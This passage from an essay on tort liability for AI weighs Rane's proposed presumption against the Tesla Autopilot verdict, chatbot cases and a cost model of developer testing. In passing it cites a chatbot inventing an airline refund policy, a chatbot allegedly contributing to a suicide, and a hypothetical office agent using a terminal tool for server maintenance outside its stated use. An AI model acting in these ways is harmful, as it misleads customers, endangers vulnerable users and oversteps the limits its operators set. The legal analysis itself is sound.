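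In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the awards as $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Some accounts give a total of $329 million, which includes the share of compensation the jury attributed to the driver, McGee. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if McGee had sued, he would have recovered nothing in most states under the same division of blame.

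In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked that court to reject what it sees as a new duty to adopt non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general want the judgment thrown out or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

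The foreseeable behaviour in this case was largely the driver's. Tesla stated conditions of use but sold a product that worked outside them. The driver's 23 strikeouts were good evidence of what this driver would do. The developer of the office agent would be in a similar position if it wrote "not for server maintenance" in the manual but left the terminal tool switched on.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue most of her claims that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. That ruling established only that the claims could succeed if her allegations were true. Neither ruling required an estimate of how often a language model would misbehave, nor did those in *Bridges* or *Benavides*.

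### The foreseeability paradox

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that foreseeability works badly for AI because it rests on the assumption that people can predict each other. An ordinary person can guess what a careless driver might do, but not that a self-driving Uber would fail to recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing, as happened in a fatal crash in 2018. People also assume that a system that talks like a person has human common sense. The developer could find out more by testing, but it has little incentive to look for harm and publish what it finds.

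Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is more unpredictable than human behaviour, and that AI shouldn't make decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of its system's behaviour, having independent testers try the system on a representative sample of real uses, letting others verify the data and code, and reviewing each new use separately. Courts would ask who supplied the test data and whether the developer had suppressed unpleasant examples. Developers that did this work would have more protection in court.

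Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish tests of how their systems go wrong, but their system cards include many such tests. She also says that Tesla's attempt to blame the driver didn't convince the jury, but the jury assigned Tesla only a third of the responsibility. Her point about incentives doesn't depend on either claim.

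One objection to her remedy is that more testing creates more liability. If a test report describes a fault, an injured client's lawyer can demand the report and read it to a jury as proof that the developer knew about the fault. Punitive damages often depend on what a company knew, so a lawyer might advise the developer not to test for faults.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that they have a duty to test their products. An AI developer that hasn't tested its system can therefore still be liable for faults that competent testing would have found. It will also learn about many faults from accidents, whether it tests or not. The plaintiffs in *Benavides*, for instance, tried to introduce evidence of many earlier Tesla crashes to show that the company had notice.

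But a client still has to prove what a competent search would have found, and that is hard when only the developer has the model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has a serious fault, and that such a fault has a 30% chance of causing $10 million of harm. A test costs $200,000 and finds the fault 80% of the time, and a repair costs $1 million. Without a test report, an injured client manages to prove foreseeability in 40% of cases. The developer's average costs are then:

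| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules | $240,000 | $408,000 |
| Rane's presumption | $600,000 | $408,000 |

The objection is correct that, under the current rules, a developer saves money by not testing, but the presumption can reverse that incentive. If an untested developer always has to pay, as the second row assumes, testing becomes cheaper than not testing. Testing would still be cheaper, at $480,000, even if it gave the developer no protection in court, because most of the saving comes from repairing the fault before it does harm.

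The remedy works less well for a developer that can't pay the damages. A start-up with only $3 million can't lose more than that, so even under the presumption, skipping the test costs it $180,000 on average, which is less than the test itself costs. The same problem affects any company whose product could cause catastrophic harm costing more than its assets. Compulsory insurance or a direct legal duty to test would deal with this better than a presumption in court.

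Rane's conditions for rebutting the presumption are also too demanding before release. Nobody can publish "the full scope of model behavior", and no representative sample of real use exists for a new kind of product. If courts applied these conditions literally, no developer could meet them, and careful developers would get no more protection than careless ones. A court could instead ask whether the developer tested as well as it reasonably could at the time and acted on the results.

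A narrower protection would address developers' fear that their test reports will be used against them in court. American law already keeps certain hospital safety reports out of most lawsuits, so that staff will report errors, while leaving the patient's own medical records available as evidence. Rane would allow safe harbours for developers that are unusually open, but only in extraordinary or low-risk cases. A legislature could bar clients from using a test report to prove what the developer knew, but only if the developer had promptly sent the report to a regulator and either fixed the fault or warned its customers.
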